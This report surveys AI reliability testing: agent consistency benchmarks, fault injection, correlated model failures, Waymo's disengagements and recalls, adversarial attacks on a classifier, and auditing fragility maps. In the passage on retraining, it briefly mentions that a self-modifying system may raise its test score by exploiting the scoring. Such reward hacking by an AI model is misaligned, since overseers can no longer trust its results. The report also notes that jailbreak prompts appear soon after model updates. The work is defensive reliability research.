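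| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rules, and how serious the violations are when it does |

To measure consistency of outcome, they calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. With so few runs, luck noticeably affects the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would still average 0.2.

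Each robustness measure is accuracy under the stressor divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The combined predictability score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90% confident and fails loses 0.81 on that task.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. They report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of violations.

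The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks came from GAIA, a set of 165 assignments that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, in which the agent serves airline customers and can change their bookings. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of the tools and data, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

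Overall reliability improved only a little over those 24 months, while accuracy rose considerably. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The separate measures changed in different ways:

- Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. They tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.
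- Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.
- Stated confidence came closer to actual success rates, especially for Claude models. On GAIA, however, confidence became no better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the newest models it became worse.
- The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

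These measures depend on accuracy more than Rabanser and colleagues intend. If two agents each report their true success rate as their confidence on every task, neither indicates which tasks it will fail. Yet the combined predictability score is 0.75 for an agent with a 50% success rate and 0.95 for one with a 95% success rate. Rising accuracy alone should therefore raise this part of the score, which makes the small overall gain more disappointing.

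Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limits. They used only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the full set, the agents looked less predictable, partly because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

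### Injecting faults into agents

The finding that agents cope well with broken tools depends on how the tools break. Testers study this with fault injection, which means deliberately causing an error in one component to see how the whole system responds. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system.

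AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues described in August 2026, injects faults between an agent and its language model. It intercepts the model's response on the way back and changes it, so testers don't have to edit the agent's code. There are six basic faults:

- **Crashes:** a server error or a timeout replaces the response.
- **Omissions:** the response arrives empty or cut off at 30% of its length.
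- **Wrong values:** the text is garbled or in the wrong format.

Each fault can affect either the model's text or its instructions to tools. It can happen once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls. Across all the faults, this makes 48 combinations. Another 17 settings combine faults or place them at particular points in a task.

Truncation caused the largest loss of accuracy. A response that stops partway can look complete, and the agent may build on it. Crashes did less harm because agents usually noticed them and tried again. In the AgentChaos results, garbled text lowered accuracy by less than 7 percentage points. It is probably easier to recognise than half of a sensible plan. The AgentChaos documentation describes wrong values as the most dangerous faults in practice, which these results don't support for garbled text.

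*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern with faults in tools. It tested five agent configurations on twelve faults, with ten runs of each. The agents passed 92% of the runs where a tool failed to execute properly, but only about 48% of those where the tool returned bad data. Individual configurations passed between 33% and 73% of the runs with bad data. Rabanser and colleagues mostly injected visible faults, which may be why their agents did so well. When the search returns a superseded procedure, it returns bad data without reporting an error.

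### Does the model or the software around it matter more?

AgentChaos tested five agent systems, each with four language models. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the systems lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, averaged over the fault settings:

| Agent system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | 49 | 49 | 46 | 47 |
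| MAD | 24 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| AutoGen | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 |
| EvoMAC | 18 | 24 | 20 | 21 |

From these results, AgentChaos concludes that a system's architecture determines its robustness, not the model's capability, and that the systems rank in the same order with all four models. The table contradicts the ranking claim, because EvoMAC loses the least with Claude but the second most with each of the other three models.

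MapCoder is the most fragile with every model. Its pipeline passes work from a planner to a coder to a debugger, so a truncated plan can spoil every later step. A single early fault lowered the accuracy of pipeline systems by up to 84 points. In AutoGen, by contrast, one agent writes code and another runs it, which may reveal that something is missing.

Without MapCoder, the evidence that architecture matters is much weaker. The other three systems differ by at most 6 points with any one model, and changing the model within one of them makes a difference of 5 to 6 points. This suggests that a bad architecture can do far more damage than a change of model can repair, but that among reasonable architectures the two matter about equally. The advantage of a better architecture also shrinks if faults affect every call, in which case all the systems do badly.

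The averages also depend on the list of faults, because each of the 65 settings counts equally however often it happens in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) uses a more realistic mix of faults, based on incidents recorded in 1,774 software repositories for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It too concludes that larger models are not more tolerant of faults.

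In some systems, the choice of model makes no difference. *Alpha* (2026) compared a Llama-3 agent with a fixed script for controlling a simulated robot arm. When the researchers disturbed the arm's movements or perception, both succeeded in the same 55% of 60 matched trials. The faults evidently affected a part of the system that neither the agent nor the script could compensate for, so a better language model would probably not have helped.

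Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is also difficult. In the AgentChaos experiments, existing diagnostic methods identified the type of fault less than 53% of the time, and truncation, the most harmful type, only 4.3% of the time. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave language models 275 records of agent runs, some with one of ten injected faults and some with none. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the fault type correctly 24.8% of the time. Developers should be cautious about blaming the model for a failure in a log, because a response cut off in transit can look as if the model stopped early.

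### Errors that trigger other errors

If developers record when each part of a system makes an error, they can estimate how many of those errors originated in another part. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a model for this that Fenglian Pan and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model covers three modules of a self-driving car's perception system. One detects objects in camera images, another detects them in laser scans, and the third combines the two to locate the objects.

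The model concerns each module's failure intensity, which is roughly the expected number of errors per unit of time at a given moment. This is the sum of two terms:

intensity = the module's own baseline + an amount triggered by errors in other modules

Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, make the baseline constant and let the effect of each earlier error fade. For one of their simulations, the formula is

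λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβ e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here, λ₀ is the baseline and tⱼ is the time of an earlier error in another module. Each earlier error triggers α extra errors on average, and β determines how quickly its effect fades.

In the simulation, the location module has a baseline of 0.5 errors per unit of time, and α and β are both 0.3. An error in one of the detectors immediately raises the location module's intensity from 0.5 to 0.59, and half of the increase is gone after 2.3 units of time. The two detectors each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, which adds 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the location module's baseline, for a total of 0.62 errors per unit of time. About a fifth of these errors began in the detectors, but engineers who examined only the location module would attribute all of them to it.

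The logs don't show which errors a detector triggered, but the model gives the probability that it triggered each one. If a location error happens just after a single detection error, there is an 85% chance (0.5/0.59) that it arose in the location module itself. The fitting procedure repeatedly estimates these probabilities and uses them to improve its estimates of λ₀, α and β.

To test the model, the researchers simulated a car driving for 200 seconds and injected detection errors to imitate clear weather, snow, rain and fog. They fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20, repeating this 30 times for each scenario. They compared it with three standard models that treat each module separately and assume the error rate is constant or changes smoothly over time.

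In continuous bad weather, all the models predicted about equally well. The error rate was steady, so a model could predict it accurately without representing where the errors came from. When the bad weather was intermittent, detection errors came in bursts and caused bursts of location errors. The separate models could not represent this and did significantly worse.

Part of that advantage may have come from better information rather than from modelling the links between modules. The detection errors show when the weather is bad, which the three standard models had no information about. A model that treated the modules separately but included the weather might have closed much of the gap, but the study didn't test one. All the data are simulated, and the model assumes that errors come only from the stage immediately before.

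In a car, the effect of bad images fades because new ones soon replace them, but errors in some parts of an AI agent don't fade. A wrong note in the assistant's memory is as harmful after a month as on the first day. For such errors, β is close to zero, and the damage continues until someone deletes the note.

### When different models fail together

A developer who uses a second language model to check the assistant's answers will want to know how often both models are wrong about the same question. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that wrong answers are systematically correlated across models. Possible reasons include shared defects in the models and differences in how hard the questions are.

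Differences in question difficulty alone can make two models fail together much more often than you would expect from their overall failure rates. Suppose each model fails on 5% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, there are equal numbers of both, and on any particular question one model's failure makes the other's no more likely. Each model fails 35% of the time overall, so if their failures were unrelated across the whole set, they would fail together on about 12% of questions. They fail together on about 21% because both fail mostly on the hard questions.

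In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) tried to separate the two explanations using the results of 395 models on 27,842 questions. The typical agreement between two models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498, where zero means no more overlap than their failure rates would produce. Zinner then estimated each question's difficulty with a logistic curve like the one for power grids, but this curve gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of model ability. Its threshold is the question's difficulty, and its steepness is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With difficulty accounted for, the typical correlation between two models' failures was −0.018, which is practically zero.

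This doesn't rule out shared defects, because a question counts as "difficult" here if many models get it wrong. If nearly all of them had learned the same false fact from the same web pages, the adjustment would treat the question as difficult and remove the evidence. The result suggests that few pairs of models share weaknesses that the rest don't have, but only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare. In a new test of ten models on 1,500 questions, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained after the adjustment.

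The unadjusted figure may be more relevant to someone who relies on a second model as a check. If both models give the technician a wrong answer, it makes no difference whether the cause was a shared defect or a hard question.

Researchers disagree about whether choosing models from different companies reduces shared failures. Zinner found almost no correspondence between which models failed together and which company developed them. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models.

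The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. Zinner counts whether two models fail on the same questions, while the 2025 paper counts how often they choose the same wrong answer when both fail. Models from one company could often fail on different questions but still choose the same wrong answer when both fail. Some wrong answers are also more likely than others, which would make even unrelated models agree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by checking how often the remaining models agree on a wrong answer to the same question.

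Zinner also studied what happens when all the models receive the same bad input. A severe conflict between instructions made joint failures 4.3 times as common (95% interval 3.4 to 5.9). For two models that normally fail together on 2% of questions, that increase would raise the rate to almost 9%. This was a stress test, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

The evidence on shared false information is weaker. Giving models the same wrong evidence, rather than different wrong evidence, modestly increased joint failures in an older group of models, but the results for a newer group were too imprecise to show whether there was any effect. In both tests, replacing one model with another reduced joint failures more than varying the source of the evidence did, contrary to what Zinner had expected.

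A second model may miss a factory's superseded procedures if it reads from the same library as the first, because nothing in that library may show that a newer version exists. The assistant's developers should test both models with the same outdated documents and conflicting instructions, and record in each cell of the map how often the two are wrong together.

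## What have reliability engineers learned from using such maps?

Reliability engineers have had few chances to compare a fragility map with later failures of the same AI system. The best-documented cases are records of self-driving cars, which cover failures on the road but little of the earlier testing, and an experiment with an image classifier, which has detailed test results but included no period of real use. Engineers can learn more from these cases about how to count failures and repairs than about whether tests predict failures.

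### Disengagements in California

California lets companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a human driver ready to take over. The companies must report every disengagement, in which a car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or the driver had to take control to stay safe. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019, and Pan and colleagues have since reanalysed them. The ranges in the last column follow from the standard errors in the newer analysis.

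| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had almost four times as many disengagements as Zoox. But it drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox fewer than 100,000, so Waymo's rate per mile was only a seventh of Zoox's. Mileage here is the exposure, meaning the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. Pan and colleagues build it into their model:

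expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × e^(α + βt)

α sets the company's starting rate and β is the trend. For Cruise, β = −0.072, and e^(−0.072) is 0.93, so disengagements per mile fell by about 7% each month and by about 80% over the two years. Without the mileage term, a company that doubled its driving would seem to have become half as reliable.

The ranges depend on how much the counts vary by chance. Analysts usually assume a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so a company that expects nine disengagements in a month will typically be off by about three. Waymo's counts had about twice that variance, perhaps because its fleet or routes changed. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error of Waymo's trend by √2.03, which raised it from 0.011 to 0.016. The trend of −0.021 was 1.9 standard errors from zero before the correction but only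 1.3 after it, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

Waymo's cars may still have improved. A fall of 5% a month, which would have cut the rate by about 70% over the two years, is just within the range. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* reports that Min and colleagues did find improvement at both Waymo and Cruise. Their model follows individual vehicles, so it uses information that monthly totals discard, but its basic form also assumes Poisson variation and may make trends look too certain. Pony AI's improvement is statistically clear in the newer analysis, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the company averaged fewer than two disengagements a month.

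Disengagements are also a questionable measure of safety, because they depend on the driver as well as the car. If a company told its drivers to wait longer before taking over, its disengagement rate would fall without any change in the software. A driver who doesn't notice a hazard won't take over, so the record omits some of the most worrying cases. A cautious takeover on an empty street counts as much as one that prevents a crash. Pan and colleagues warn against simply adding collisions to the count, because collisions are rarer and more severe.

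These figures describe cars from 2017 to 2019. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator. At that pace, Waymo drives as far in about ten days as it did in the whole California study. Its driverless cars have no test driver to take over, so evidence of their failures has to come from other sources, such as crash reports and field monitoring.

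### Waymo's collisions with chains and gates

In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024) lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, and no injuries. Some cars hit gates, chains or parked vehicles, and others entered construction zones or drove in the opposing lane.

Ten days later, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates, the earliest from December 2022. Waymo reported nine more collisions with such barriers, the last on 11 December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles, which it had already replaced with a new version. Waymo released that version on 7 November 2024, and NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) confirms that every affected vehicle had it by 26 December.

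NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing this recall, an earlier recall over a collision with a utility pole, and its own data analysis (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to the trade-press article *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

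The public record doesn't establish whether Waymo forgot to test its cars on chains and gates. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists the cause as "not reported". The company attributes the collisions only to how the system detected the barriers or responded to them. It also says that its internal safety processes had identified the problem before the investigation began and that software updates were in progress. Those processes could have been reviews of earlier collisions or tests.

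If Waymo left chains out of its tests, a more complete list of stressors would have helped. If it tested too few chains, more tests would have helped. Waymo might instead have found the weakness and judged it tolerable for a time. The map would then have been right, and any mistake would have been in the decision to keep driving.

The 16 collisions also don't show how fragile the software was, because Waymo doesn't say how often its cars encountered such barriers. One collision in 100 encounters would be alarming, but one in a million might be better than human drivers manage. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions but gives no rates. Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a collision to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in one.

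After the update, a Waymo car in Los Angeles still touched a closed barrier arm at a car park in July 2025. The car stopped for the arm, then moved slowly forward into it, according to a federal crash report reposted in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. It had apparently detected the arm, so the fault was probably in how it responded.

Later recalls involved other specific conditions:

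- **School buses:** In September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers only software from the release of 20 August 2025 until that of 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the problem or made it worse.
- **Floods:** Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April 2026.
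- **Closed freeway lanes:** A recall of 3,871 vehicles in June 2026 concerned cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving, according to NHTSA (2026).

An overall rate of disengagements or crashes per mile would hardly reveal these weaknesses, because each condition occurs in only a tiny share of the miles. Total mileage still helps in estimating how common a problem may be. After one Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus while students were getting off, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's cars were driving so many miles each week.

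### Accelerated testing

Ordinary driving takes a long time to produce enough encounters with floods or chains. Engineers face the same problem with parts that last for decades, and they solve it with accelerated tests, which make failures happen sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds for AI systems, which they credit to Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*:

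- **More use:** Testers run more tasks in the same time. They might ask the maintenance assistant a year's worth of questions in a day.
- **Harder inputs:** Testers add errors or adversarial changes, or train the system on data in which some classes are rare.
- **Harsher surroundings:** Testers impose bad weather, changed data formats or broken tools.

Researchers have also injected errors into a simulated car's perception modules. In a study of rare classes, Lian and colleagues ran two classifiers 252 times on biological data, varying the mix of three classes. Training on a balanced mix generally gave the highest accuracy.

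To carry a result over to normal use, engineers need an acceleration factor, the ratio of normal life to life under stress. If the factor is 50 and 5% of parts fail within 1,000 hours of testing, about 5% should fail within 50,000 hours of normal use. For some electronic parts, the factor comes from the Arrhenius equation, which relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature:

r = A exp(−E / kT)

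Here, r is the reaction rate, A is a constant, E is the energy needed to start the reaction, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so 1,000 hours in an oven represent almost nine years of use. If E is 0.5 electronvolts, the factor is only 22 and the same test represents about two and a half years. Even with a well-established law, the estimate depends heavily on E, which engineers have to measure separately.

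AI systems have no comparable law for typing errors or adversarial noise, so testers have to fit a curve to their results and extend it to milder conditions. The choice of curve can greatly change the answer, as it did in the assistant's typing-error test.

The stressed system also has to fail in the same way as it would in normal use. The assistant might misread a part number when 5% of characters are wrong, but not understand the question when 60% are wrong. If a developer fixed the second problem by making the assistant ask for a clearer question, it might still misread part numbers.

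Running more tasks avoids both problems, but only if failures depend on the amount of use and not on the passage of time. If testers ask a year's questions in one day, the system will answer them all from the current document library. The test can't show what happens after the document office has spent a year falling behind, unless the testers also age the library.

Time to failure can be measured in conversation turns instead of hours. Li, Krishnan and Padman, whose work Pan and colleagues cite, counted the turns before a language model contradicted itself under adversarial pressure. Abrupt changes in meaning sharply raised the risk, and a statistical model could give a warning before the first inconsistent answer. The warning could be useful during a conversation, but it doesn't show how often ordinary users will create those conditions.

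### An attacked image classifier

Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, used harder inputs to study how a system fails and recovers. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* describes the procedure. The researchers trained a network to about 70% accuracy on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They used 10,000 other photographs to create attacks, mixed attacked and clean photographs, and counted every misclassification as a failure. They then retrained the network on the mixture and attacked it again, repeating this for about 30 rounds.

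The researchers used two kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method changes all the pixels at once, in the direction that most increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps. The researchers chose the noise level, ε, at random between 0 and 1, with narrower ranges in some scenarios. If the pixel values also run from 0 to 1, as they commonly do, the strongest noise can push every colour value to one extreme or the other and destroy the picture. Failures at that level would be weak evidence about the network, because a person couldn't classify the picture either.

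Accuracy fell when the attacks began, then recovered and improved as the network learned from attacked pictures. To track these changes, Faddi and colleagues borrowed growth models from ordinary software engineering. These models assume that a program contains a limited number of failures and that testers find a share of the remaining ones in each round. With 1,000 failures and a share of 10%, testers should find 100 in the first round, 90 in the second and 81 in the third.

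The researchers let the share depend on conditions such as the noise level and the mix of attacks:

share found in a round = 1 − (1 − h)^g

Here, h is the basic share and g is a multiplier calculated from the conditions. If h = 10% and a stronger attack raises g from 1 to 2, the share becomes 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so the first round should reveal 190 failures instead of 100. Without this adjustment, a round of weak attacks could be mistaken for an improvement in the network.

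Faddi and colleagues fitted the models to 90% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The models that included the conditions tracked the total number of misclassifications more closely than those that didn't. To model accuracy, they used a separate model that adds up the changes from one round to the next. The best version also let conditions interact, so the effect of noise could depend on the type of attack.

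This is a fairly modest test of prediction, because the last 10% of 30 rounds is only three rounds, and they used the same network, photographs and types of attack as the earlier ones. The idea that there is a limited number of failures to find also fits a classifier less well than ordinary software. When a programmer corrects a line of code, that error usually stays corrected, but retraining can make a network fail on pictures it used to get right, and attackers can keep making new pictures. A network that started at 70% accuracy would misclassify about 1,500 of every 5,000 clean pictures, so many of the early failures may have happened even without an attack.

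The experiment shows that engineers can measure recovery as well as failure, and can partly separate the effect of retraining from the effect of easier tests. It doesn't show how well the network would perform outside the laboratory, where fog or a dirty lens might produce unusual pictures.

### Retraining as a repair

Engineers use "reliability growth" to mean a steady fall in the failure rate. They try to achieve it with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). For the maintenance assistant, someone would record each dangerous answer together with the software version, the retrieved documents and the number of questions asked. An engineer would look for the cause and fix it, and the team would then check whether the failure rate had fallen.

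Pan and colleagues count retraining, a changed policy or tighter permissions as repairs. They suggest also counting the changes that self-modifying AI systems make to themselves. Each change the system keeps would get a version number, independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after. They also want a person to confirm important changes, because a higher test score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the scoring.

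Comparing failure rates before and after a repair takes a surprising amount of data. Suppose the assistant gives 12 dangerous answers to 40,000 questions, the developers retrain it, and it then gives 3 to 30,000. The rate has fallen by two-thirds, from 3 to 1 per 10,000. But if the retraining had no effect, there would still be about a 6% chance that 3 or fewer of the 15 dangerous answers would come after it. Excess variation like that in Waymo's disengagements would make chance an even more plausible explanation.

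A repair can also look more effective than it is because of when it is made. Developers are most likely to retrain a system after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better whatever they do. If the document office tidied its library in the same week, the failure rate might fall for that reason too. The developers could avoid some of these problems by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of the technicians and comparing the two groups over the same period.

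Unlike most mechanical repairs, retraining can change a system's behaviour everywhere. Training the assistant to refuse outdated procedures might make it refuse current ones as well. Waymo's school-bus recall may be an example of an update with an unwanted effect, though the dates of the affected software don't prove it. After retraining, a team therefore needs to measure the rates of the other failures as well as the one it repaired.

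Lists of incidents can't supply these rates. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* describes an analysis of 126 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Seventy-two concerned reliability, and 29 of those involved deaths or injuries. Such entries help engineers learn how systems fail, but not how likely a failure is, because nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported.

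### Do laboratory results predict failures in service?

Developers could test a fragility map well by predicting the number of failures before release and comparing it with the number that occur. They would base the prediction on the map and on how often each condition arises in use. For example, if a simulated car hits one gate in 20,000 and the fleet will meet 100,000 gates next year, they should expect about five collisions. If 40 occur, either the simulated gates were too easy or the real ones differ in some way that matters.

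None of the three cases allows this comparison. The California records include mileage but no earlier test results broken down by condition, while Faddi and colleagues have test results but no record of use. Waymo has presumably kept both, but its recall report doesn't include its test results or the number of barriers its cars encountered.

The evidence for AI agents is no better. Pan and colleagues note that recent studies measure how agents handle broken tools and repeated tasks, but that most use simulated work or faults the researchers invented. Pan and colleagues want field observations to confirm these findings before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. They also call for a shared record of failures that includes exposure, software versions, tools and memory, though companies often keep such data private.

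Laboratory tests can still be useful even if they don't give accurate failure rates. If a car hits a chain in a realistic simulation, its developers have a good reason to investigate, even if they can't say how often this will happen on the road. Comparisons between versions may also match road results better than the rates do, because an unrealistic feature of the simulator may affect both versions alike. This is only a reasonable guess, but developers could check it by seeing whether the version that does better in tests also has fewer failures per mile on the road.

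A low failure rate in the laboratory is harder to trust than a high one, because it covers only the conditions tested and the simulator may leave out something important. The simulator for ACAS X, for example, assumed perfect sensors. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting early uses of AI agents to tasks where a person confirms the result, and blocking irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field.

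### Do fixed tests go out of date?

A test that predicts failures well this year may not do so next year. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI developers rely too much on tests made once, before release. Users and attackers change their behaviour, and prompts that get around a language model's safeguards often appear within days of an update. Developers also have incomplete knowledge of the world, and a system optimised for a narrow set of tests may get worse at everything else, so a good score can make people overconfident.

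Jin and Lee want AI systems to become antifragile, meaning that each shock should leave a system better able to handle later ones. They propose controlled exposure to rare events, continuous monitoring, and stress tests in simulations or on a small scale, where the system can fail without lasting harm. They use "antifragile" more broadly than Pravin and colleagues, who applied it to the layers of a network.

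They support the argument with a mathematical result about plans based on a mistaken picture of the world. Suppose a car's software values a route through a car park at 100, but its true value is 60 because there is a chain across the exit. The software values the best alternative at 97, and its true value is 95. The loss from choosing the wrong route is at least

c − (δ + ε)

where c is the error in the value of the chosen route, δ is how much better that route seemed, and ε is the error in the value of the alternative. Here, the loss is at least 40 − (3 + 2) = 35, which is exactly the difference between 95 and 60. More tests in a simulator without chains would not reduce it, because the software would keep choosing the same route.

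Jin and Lee conclude from results like this that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems, which is a stronger claim than they prove. One of their theorems states that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, someone can construct a mistaken picture that leads to a terrible plan. This shows that such mistakes are possible almost anywhere, but not that every system will make one. They also don't directly compare systems maintained their way with systems that developers test conventionally and update often, so the practical benefit is unproven.

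Chains across driveways are not new, so Waymo's collisions with them can be explained without any change in the world. The school-bus recall is perhaps a better example of a test going out of date, because the recall covered only a few software releases. A test of the version before 20 August 2025 might have been perfectly accurate and still have given no warning of problems in the next version.

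Jin and Lee want to keep conventional robustness tests, which they consider an essential safety net. Fixed tests are also the simplest way to tell whether a system has changed. Suppose last year's assistant failed 10% of last year's questions, and this year's fails 15% of a new set. This year's assistant could still be better, because the new questions could be harder. The developers can find out only by giving both versions the same test. If last year's assistant fails 25% of the new questions, the questions are harder and this year's assistant is better at them.

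Keeping last year's questions also helps developers find lost abilities that new questions alone would not reveal. If the new version fails 14% of the old questions, it has lost some ability that the old version had, even though it does better on the new set. But if developers repeatedly train the assistant on the old questions, or choose versions by their scores on them, good scores on those questions will eventually mean very little.

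## How is a fragility map audited and kept current?

Before people rely on a fragility map, someone should check how its makers produced it. An auditor can ask seven questions, roughly in this order, because more tests cannot make up for a vague definition of failure.

1. Is failure defined clearly enough for two people to score the same answer alike?
2. Do the listed conditions match real use?
3. Did each perturbation do what its label says?
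4. Is the scoring right?
5. Are there enough tests in each cell?
6. Can another team reproduce the cells?
7. Which version of the system did the developers test?

### Definitions, conditions and labels

A definition of failure that suits most people may be wrong for the people who use the system. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association removed from its website in May 2023. Tessa sometimes recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit", which may be reasonable advice for someone who wants to lose weight but can harm someone with an eating disorder. The article recommends asking each affected group how the system could fail for them before discussing anything technical.

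To check the conditions, an auditor of the maintenance assistant could take 200 recent questions from the factory's logs and try to place each one in a cell of the map. If 30 don't fit anywhere, the map doesn't cover about 15% of real use, with a 95% interval of 11% to 21%. The severity levels also need to be compared with the logs.

The auditor can check the labels by answering a sample of the altered questions without seeing the intended answers. If the alteration accidentally changed the correct answer in 5% of a cell's tests, a perfect system would seem to fail 5% of them. Golsefid, whose checks for such mistakes rely partly on language models, recommends comparing a sample of the models' decisions with human ones.

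### Are there enough tests?

When a cell has no failures in n independent tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a cell passes all n of its tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate at which n tests in a row would all pass only 5% of the time. For 60 tests, the limit is 4.9%. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests with no failures, or about 4,740 with one failure. Doing this for all 35 cells of a map like Golsefid's would take more than 100,000 tests, so developers may want to reserve such precision for the cells where a failure could injure someone.

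The usual formula for a 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is useless for a clean cell. If the assistant passes all 20 tests, the formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it also performs badly in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

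(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 tests without a failure, both methods put the failure rate between 0% and about 16%.

Golsefid's cells have 128 tests on average. At 80% accuracy, a cell of that size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which makes the collapse points uncertain. The collapse threshold for o4-mini was 78%, so a cell with a measured accuracy of 76% could easily have a true accuracy above the threshold.

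The 7 points also assume that the tests are independent, which versions of the same problem are not, and Golsefid made all the tests from 100 seed problems. If each seed contributes m tests to a cell and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 32 seeds, four tests from each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The uncertainty rises from 7 to 11 points, and the 128 tests are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. Golsefid's cells can draw on up to 100 seeds, so the effect there is probably smaller. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions could more than triple the standard error on two popular benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues warn that even with this adjustment, the intervals are too narrow when there are few questions. They prefer a Bayesian model that gives each group its own difficulty.

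### False alarms among many cells

An auditor who compares 35 cells with the baseline, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect nearly two false alarms even if no stressor has any effect. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 83%.

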